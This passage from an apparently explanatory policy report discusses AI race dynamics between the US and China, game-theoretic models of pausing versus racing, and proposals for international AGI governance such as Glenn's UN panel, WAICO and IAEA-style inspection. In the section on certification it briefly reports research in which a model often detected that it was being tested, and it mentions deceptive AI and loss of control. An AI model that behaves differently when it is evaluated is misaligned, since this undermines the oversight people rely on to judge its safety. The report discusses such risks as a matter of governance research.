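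The United States and China may also disagree about how much latecomers gain. China's emphasis on spreading the use of AI is one reason panellists at the Federation of American Scientists' forum cautioned against treating the competition as a symmetric race. A government that expects to benefit mainly from using AI has less to lose by coming second. But a single government that expects the winner to take everything can start a race. The panellists also thought limited transparency and military uses of AI could increase the risk of miscalculation.

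### Whether greater danger helps

If shared danger is what makes cooperation rational, then growing fear of AI should make an agreement easier. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, make this case for superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant areas. In their model, a leader and a laggard each choose to pause or to race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how costly the catastrophe would be and how far ahead the leader is, they find four situations:

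- Both pause, because nothing they could win is worth the danger.
- Both race, which is most likely when they are almost level.
- Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.
- The leader pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

The last possibility is a warning to anyone who hopes that one country could lead by example. A pause is easier to sustain if winning brings a smaller advantage, or if neither side is sure that superintelligence is possible. In "Racing Toward Clarity", a paper in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues almost the opposite, that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable.

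Roussel and colleagues think a joint pause is becoming more plausible because people increasingly fear a loss of control. They cite open letters from researchers and a poll in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Two of the seven co-authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned polling on the question and published a statement calling for a ban. Polls of Americans are also weak evidence of what leaders in Washington would do, and no evidence of what leaders in Beijing would do. A better sign is that fears of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), although its title suggests that the two are unlikely to slow AI down.

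*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the reverse conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which rational players deploy AGI early even though they expect a net loss, because the winner takes nearly everything and waiting is worth little. In this model, greater danger makes the region larger. In the coordination game, racing can be rational even when it leads to disaster, because a state that is certain its rival will race faces the danger either way and can only choose whether to compete for the prize.

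The two papers disagree mainly about what each state expects of its rival. More fear helps the states stop together if both think the other might stop, but it changes nothing or makes things worse if both are sure the other won't. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* proposes making developers legally liable for harm. No court could collect damages after human extinction, but the paper argues that the same alignment failures would also cause smaller disasters, so the threat of paying for those would discourage developers from risking either. Liability has the advantage that a government can introduce it alone, although it would do little to restrain a developer in another country.

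Some strategists would rather make a race less dangerous than prevent it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should become more resilient and learn to counter an adversary's AI-enabled military capabilities, without trying to win the race or slow it.

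Resilience can weaken or strengthen the motive to race, depending on what it protects against. Better defences against a rival's weapons increase what a country keeps if it comes second, so it has less reason to race. Better protection against the shared disaster makes racing less dangerous, so it has more reason to race. In the worked game, cutting the loss from 1,000 to 400 moves both states from the first row to the second, and each ends up with 10 instead of 50. Protection against disasters is still worth having, but it increases the need for an agreement.

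### What players chose in Two Moonshots

RAND's "Two Moonshots" exercises give some idea of how Americans might weigh these considerations under pressure. In the scenario, China starts a crash programme to reach AGI and an American company claims to have it already. Predd and colleagues found that players who were more afraid of falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's, while those more worried about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

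Players who thought the advantage of being first would be decisive favoured more aggressive action, even though this would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. The more weight players gave this advantage, the more seriously they considered steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. To speed up American progress, players often suggested more investment and looser energy rules, and some proposed giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

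The models predict roughly this behavior. A player who expects a decisive advantage sees a large gain from racing, while one who fears a catastrophe sees a large shared loss. The exercises don't show which group would prevail in a real White House, or how Beijing would respond to an offer of restraint.

The split among the players reveals a weakness in models in which both sides agree on the danger. Suppose the prize is 100, and one government believes the possible loss is 400 while the other believes it is 1,000. The first will race and the second will hold back, expecting a result of −30. A joint scientific assessment of the danger could therefore be more useful than a promise of restraint, if both governments believed it. The players wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage. If it would not, the case for an aggressive response would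 be much weaker.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects rivalry and the need for some coordination to remain in constant tension. It recommends that the US government use diplomatic channels with China on AI, and also run an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China's AI development. Each recommendation could be sensible on its own, but Beijing might have less faith in the diplomacy if it learned of the exercise.

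### Agreements on taxes, data and financial stability

Governments can cooperate without agreeing to slow AI. The University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can make the race safer without slowing it, and that Washington can have an interest in doing so without trusting Beijing or sharing its best models. Cooperation on taxes, economic data and financial stability requires even less, because a country can take part and still develop AI as fast as it likes.

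Cheating on an economic agreement is also less dangerous for the other side. Suppose two countries exchange monthly figures on which jobs are disappearing. Providing the figures costs each country 1 unit a year, and receiving them is worth 3 units. A country that stops providing them saves 1 unit in the first year. If its partner then stops too, it loses the net benefit of 2 units in every later year. The partner has lost little and can retaliate at once, whereas a country that discovers its rival has secretly built AGI may have no chance to respond.

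A larger economic effect from AI can lead two states to race when they would otherwise have held back. It also makes shared data on the disruption more useful, while hardly changing the temptation to withhold it. The same is broadly true of shared data on lending to AI companies, though Britain or South Korea probably has more reason than China to share this data, because China's controls on capital flows limit its exposure to a crash.

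Cooperating on tax is harder. When two countries compete for AI profits, each can gain by undercutting the other's tax rate whether the profits are small or large, so a bigger AI industry gives them more to gain or lose without making either more willing to cooperate. Tax rates are public, which makes most cheating easy to see, although governments can offer companies private deals. A more serious problem is that a country where the profits already are may be better off without an agreement. Verification can't solve this, so the other countries would have to offer it something in return for joining.

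Economic cooperation can also start without the most difficult rival, whereas a limit on AI development fails if one capable country ignores it. If Canada and Denmark share data on layoffs, for example, they both benefit even if China stays out. Data on which firms use advanced AI might reveal something about military suppliers, but sharing only totals for each occupation would avoid most of this risk.

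An economic agreement could even make the race less intense. If the leading country credibly promised to share its gains, coming second would be less frightening, as in the version of the worked game where latecomers receive 40% of the prize. The promise would have to hold even after the leader no longer needed its rivals' cooperation. It would be more believable if the leader still depended on foreign chips and customers, because other countries could then punish it for breaking the promise.

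## Proposals for international institutions

An agreement to share layoff data, test results or AI profits needs someone to collect the figures and check that each country keeps its promises. The most ambitious plan for new global bodies comes from nine experts led by Jerome Glenn, head of the Millennium Project, a futures think tank. In May 2025 they proposed a special session of the UN General Assembly on AGI, a global observatory, a certification system, a convention and possibly an agency. A year later, Glenn was still asking governments to take the first step. Governments have agreed on much weaker arrangements, mostly for AI similar to today's.

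### The panel and the Council behind it

The experts wrote for the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), an association of former Assembly presidents. Despite its name, the Council is not an organ of the UN, and it can't put a resolution to a vote or spend UN money. In 2009 three countries requested observer status for it, but some delegations did not regard it as an intergovernmental organisation and the sponsors withdrew the request, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. In *Governance of the transition to AGI*, published on his blog dw2 (2025), David Wood compares the Council to Britain's House of Lords, although the Lords, unlike the Council, can amend and delay laws.

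The Council called for the panel at a meeting in Seoul in 2024. In April 2025, 14 former presidents met in Bratislava, welcomed an interim report and asked for the final version to go to the Assembly's president. A Slovak diplomat, Galbavy (2025), sent their declaration to UN members in *Letter dated 22 April 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*. The declaration also renewed the hope for observer status. The panel's members included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the investor Jaan Tallinn, and Lan Xue from China. All served in a personal capacity, according to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, so Xue's support doesn't commit the Chinese government.

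The panel's report, also available in Dutch as UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), contains two definitions of AGI. The introduction defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The attached mandate adds that AGI could edit its own code and act autonomously. A system that did most office work but couldn't rewrite itself would meet only the first definition. The first definition is more useful to a finance ministry because such a system could still replace the staff of an insurer's claims department.

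### What each recommendation would take

A *special session* would bring all 193 UN members together to discuss AGI. An open letter asked the Assembly's president to convene one, according to Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*. But the UN Charter requires a request from the Security Council or a majority of members (97 countries). Slides for the Council show that by May 2026 Glenn was looking to member states for that request (Glenn 2026, in *Artificial General Intelligence*). A session could pass only recommendations, but governments could easily widen its scope by adding jobs and taxes to the agenda.

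A *global observatory* would follow research towards AGI and give governments early warnings about security. It could begin with published work, but companies hold many of the most important results and have no duty to show them to the UN. The observatory might do better to work with regulators that can demand this information, such as the EU's AI Office, than to seek powers of its own. The World Economic Forum's AGI council suggested in July 2026 that new capabilities may appear in cybersecurity before they appear in benchmarks, so the observatory could watch for them there. The panel gave the observatory no economic task. Adding one would take little extra work, since staff who test whether a model can find software flaws could also test whether it can keep a company's books.

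The *certification system* is the hardest proposal to assess because the report never describes it. The paragraph on it only repeats an earlier passage about the need for robust governance. According to Glenn's slides, certifiers would verify that an AGI is secure, under control, aligned with human values and not deceptive. Nobody can yet do this reliably, and the panel cites research in which a model often detected that it was being tested. Certifiers would need access to the models, and governments would have to keep uncertified ones off the market. The system would cover only safety, so it would not address job losses.

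A *framework convention* sets general aims and leaves most of the binding detail to later protocols. The proposed convention would define levels of risk, match each to a response, from standards and licences to joint research facilities, and set red lines for development. It would also aim to distribute AGI's benefits fairly, which is the only explicit economic aim in the recommendations. A convention binds only the countries that join it, and the United States normally needs a two-thirds Senate vote to ratify a treaty.

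Environmental treaties offer mixed precedents. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first protocol with binding targets took effect only in 2005, without the United States. The ozone convention of 1985 led to a protocol with binding cuts that took effect in 1989. A small number of companies made most of the ozone-depleting chemicals, which made that agreement easier. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI too, but manufacturers could find substitutes for the chemicals, and no government expected its economy to depend on them.

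The panel asked only for a feasibility study of a *UN agency*, ideally a fast one. It mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a possible model but warned that AGI is far more complex to govern. A study needs a few experts and a small budget, but the agency itself might need a treaty, inspectors and access to data centres. The UN is poorly equipped to take this on. *At the U.N. General Assembly, Competition May Outdo Cooperation* (Gowan, Forti and Sekijima, 2026) describes its recurrent financial shortfalls and its political irrelevance to some major world crises. An agency as large as the IAEA, whose regular budget exceeds €400 million, would cost more than a tenth as much as the UN's regular budget.

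The economy is a minor theme in the report. The panel lists six dangers and mentions mass unemployment only in part of one sentence under the fourth, on inequality and concentrated power. No recommendation covers taxes, wages or income support. Glenn's slides give seven reasons why technological unemployment could be different this time, including how fast technology now spreads over the internet, but the recommendations on the later slides are the same as the report's.

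The panel also doesn't estimate how much AGI would change output or incomes, so it can't show that the economic effect is large enough to justify joint planning. It argues instead that the dangers cross borders and could be catastrophic, which would be a reason to plan jointly even if AGI added nothing to GDP.

### The studies behind the proposals

The panel grew out of a three-part study by the Millennium Project. In the first part, 55 AGI specialists from six places, including the United States, China and Russia, answered 22 questions. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute funded it, according to The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2025). In the second part, 335 people from 65 countries assessed about 40 possible rules and five models of global governance. In the third, Glenn and four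 others each wrote a scenario running to 2035.

The second part was a *real-time Delphi*, an online survey that stays open for weeks so that people can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons. This works well when one respondent knows something the others don't. But a confident early majority can also sway the others, so agreement at the end is weaker evidence than agreement among people who answered separately. The survey had about five respondents per country, many of them futurists and diplomats, so it can show what interested people think might work but not what their governments would accept. According to Mindplex, the highest-rated model was a hybrid system in which people and AI govern together, but the panel's recommendations give AI no such role.

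The World Economic Forum's council addressed similar issues in *International Collaboration and Strategic Competition*, a briefing paper published in April 2026. The paper sets out a framework for global governance, risk management and coordinated action. Its goals are resilience, competitiveness and broadly shared prosperity, which are closer to a finance minister's concerns than the UN report is. But competitiveness is an awkward goal for a global plan, because countries often pursue it at each other's expense. The forum is a private body, so its council can't commit governments to anything either.

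The agreement between these groups is weaker evidence than it seems, because their membership overlaps. Bengio sat on Glenn's panel and co-chairs both the forum's council and the UN's own scientific panel on AI.

### What governments have agreed

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN's advisory body on AI, proposed an international scientific panel and regular talks between governments, but did not recommend creating an agency. The General Assembly created the panel and the talks in August 2025.

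The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess existing research and report every year. Its co-chairs presented preliminary findings just before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In Glenn's slides, Bengio regrets that the panel has no working group on AGI, though one group covers misalignment. He reports that most members worry more about current harms, inequality, concentrated power and the environment, and that some resist anything more hypothetical. Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* criticises the panel for this and calls for it to make AGI its main concern.

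For economic planning, a panel concerned with inequality is a better start than one that studies only loss of control over AI. The resistance to considering hypothetical scenarios is a bigger problem, because a collapse in office wages is also hypothetical.

Other forums have mostly dealt with the spread of today's AI.

| Forum | What exists | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Yearly assessments of research | Both, but AGI only through work on misalignment |
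| UN Global Dialogue | Talks on safety, access, rights and economic effects | Economic effects |
| India summit, February 2026 | Voluntary declaration on access, skills, growth and trust | Economic effects |
| G7 | Code of conduct for advanced AI; plans for adoption and work | Economic effects; safety of advanced AI, but not AGI by name |
| G20 | Work on access and development in 2025, on innovation in 2026 | Economic effects |
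| OECD | Principles, measures of AI's abilities, research on jobs | Both |
| APEC, a forum of 21 Pacific economies | AI initiative for 2026–2030 on innovation, skills and infrastructure | Economic effects |

"Economic effects" in most of these rows means the gains from adoption. None of the forums has an agreed plan for a large fall in wages or tax revenue.

Still, some of the work could serve that purpose. The OECD rates AI on nine scales, such as language and problem-solving, and the top level of each is full human ability. This is already close to the observatory that Glenn's panel wanted. At the India summit, several leading AI companies promised to publish aggregated information on how people use their models, to help governments make policy on jobs and skills.

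The G7 could also use reports on its code to collect economic evidence. By February 2026, 25 organisations in nine countries had reported on how they follow the code, according to the OECD's head, Mathias Cormann. He was speaking at a session in New Delhi, recorded in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), where participants also discussed sharing information on AI failures and near misses, perhaps leading to an international incident centre. If the G7 added a question to the reporting form about which occupations' tasks a new model can do, labour ministries would get a warning without a new institution.

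### Why the United States rejects central governance

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. He repeated this at the India summit. The administration believes that international bureaucracy would slow innovation, that nations should make their own decisions, and that UN discussions focus too much on social equity and speculative risks. The General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. American diplomats said the panel went beyond the UN's mandate.

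The worry about bureaucracy is reasonable for licences, because a developer might wait a year for a committee to approve a useful product, but it doesn't explain a vote against experts who only write reports. In January 2026 the US administration also announced that it would leave the UN's climate panel, which has no power over anyone. So making a UN body weaker may not be enough to win American support.

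The United States does accept some international cooperation on AI. It endorsed the India summit's declaration and APEC's AI initiative, which are voluntary and mostly about using AI. It also wants other countries to buy American AI systems, but restricts exports of the chips and technology it considers most sensitive. A data-sharing agreement would therefore have a better chance at the OECD, where the United States is a member and much of the work is statistical, than at the United Nations.

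### China's world AI organisation

China's government proposed a world AI organisation in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at that year's APEC summit. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO is independent of the UN, although the UN secretary-general attended the signing.

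Eight more countries soon joined, bringing the total to 37, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. The 37 include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, but not India or any G7 or EU country. In *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization*, a self-published account of a Foreign Ministry briefing, Mchunu (2026) counts 38 founding members and reports that China ratified the agreement in November.

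A council of members makes WAICO's decisions and a secretariat carries them out. WAICO has three priorities: building poorer countries' capacity to use AI, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the UN's work on AI. None of these concerns AGI or displaced workers. It will also try to harmonise technical standards, according to RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states.

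China's stated reason is fairness. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 26, 2026* (2026), Guo argues that every country has a right to the basic means of developing AI independently, and that global governance can't become fairer until developing countries have more capacity and a stronger voice. Beijing also presents American export controls as an attempt to preserve technological dominance, according to PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*.

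China also has commercial reasons. If a ministry in Lusaka trains its staff on Chinese models and adopts Chinese technical standards, it will probably buy Chinese systems later. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will become a plural forum or a way of spreading Chinese-led standards.

China's offer is small so far. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). If all of them were split evenly among the other 36 listed members, each would get about 28 a year. Laos and Cameroon, both founding members, have little bargaining power elsewhere, so even this may be more than they would get from a convention that the United States won't sign.

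### What developing countries want

Developing countries have asked mainly for access to computing power, help with skills and a real say in the rules. They have good reason to feel left out. The UN's advisory body looked at seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them, while 118 countries, most of them developing, took part in none.

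Ministers also want protection from harms their citizens already face. At the New Delhi session, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, described fraud, scams and deepfakes as immediate problems, and warned that standards without enforcement would be strong only "on paper". Malaysia has helped establish a network on AI safety among Southeast Asian countries. Sangbu Kim of the World Bank wanted rich countries and large AI companies to share their defences with poorer countries. A poorer country often has to accept an AI system unchanged, even if the developer built it for different conditions and a different tolerance for risk.

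These demands make a special session easier to call, since developing countries have enough votes to do so without American or Chinese consent. But they also make it less useful for Glenn's purpose, because those countries would probably spend much of the session on access and money. Bengio's account of the scientific panel suggests that it would be hard to draw attention to AGI.

The sums under discussion are tiny compared with what it would cost to close the gap. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund to build AI capacity in developing countries. By the earlier rough estimate, raising the poorest countries' gains from AI to the American level would cost some $240 billion a year by the tenth year, so the fund would cover about five days of that spending.

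Tallinn told the New Delhi session that the rest of the world has more people and economic power than the leading AI countries. He is right about the totals, since the United States and China produce a little over two-fifths of world output. But the other countries would need a common position to use that power, and Brazil, Japan, Nigeria and Germany want different things from AI.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

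The IAEA, founded in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they don't divert material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with what they find, using seals, cameras and samples. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a country breaks its commitments, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

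An AI inspector would have less to count, since anyone who steals a model can copy it in hours. Advanced chips are easier to track, but better algorithms keep reducing the number needed to train a given model. At the recent pace, a dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 1,600 in four years. Inspectors would then have to watch ever smaller data centres, most of which do ordinary work.

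The IAEA also mainly inspects countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept some inspections but don't have to open their military programmes. An AGI agency that followed this model would inspect countries such as Malaysia thoroughly but not the secret projects of the United States and China, where AGI is most likely to appear.

Glenn argues in the Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* that shared fear of an uncontrolled nuclear arms race led to agreements to manage it during the Cold War, and that fear of an AGI race should do the same. But the first agreement to limit American and Soviet long-range missiles came in 1972, 27 years after the first atomic bomb, and relied on satellites that could count launch sites. If AGI arrives by 2030, governments will have much less time to build trust, and they can't use satellites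 to check what a data centre is computing.

The most useful part of the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is economic. The IAEA offers countries access to a valuable technology alongside its inspections, and some benefit-sharing proposals would similarly offer access to AI in return for limits on its development. But an AGI agency modeled on the IAEA would have no say over the wages of workers such as accountants, just as nuclear inspectors have no say over what electricity workers earn.

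### Where the climate comparison fails

Hundreds of scientists review published studies for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which does no research of its own. Its reports inform policy without prescribing it, and governments approve the summary line by line. This process is slow, but it makes it harder for a government to dismiss the findings later.

The UN's AI panel works in a similar way, except that governments don't approve its text line by line. It has to be faster than the IPCC, which takes about seven years to complete a full set of reports. On METR's trend, the length of software tasks AI can complete would increase about 4,000-fold in that time. The AI panel's schedule suits this pace much better, since it reports every year and can update the Assembly twice a year. The drawback is that governments have agreed to less of what it writes.

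The other difference is access to evidence. Climate scientists can measure temperatures and carbon dioxide themselves, and they publish most of their data. AI companies hold much of the evidence on what their models can do, who uses them and for what purposes. Without access to that evidence, a panel of 40 experts would depend on whatever the companies chose to publish.

The climate panel is still the better model for economic questions. One of its three working groups assesses ways to cut emissions, including what they cost. An equivalent group on AI could explain why estimates of AI's effect on GDP differ so widely, and which measurements would narrow the range. UN members could ask the existing AI panel for this without a treaty or a new agency. The United States couldn't veto the request in the General Assembly, but it could make the group's work much harder by discouraging American companies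 from supplying data.
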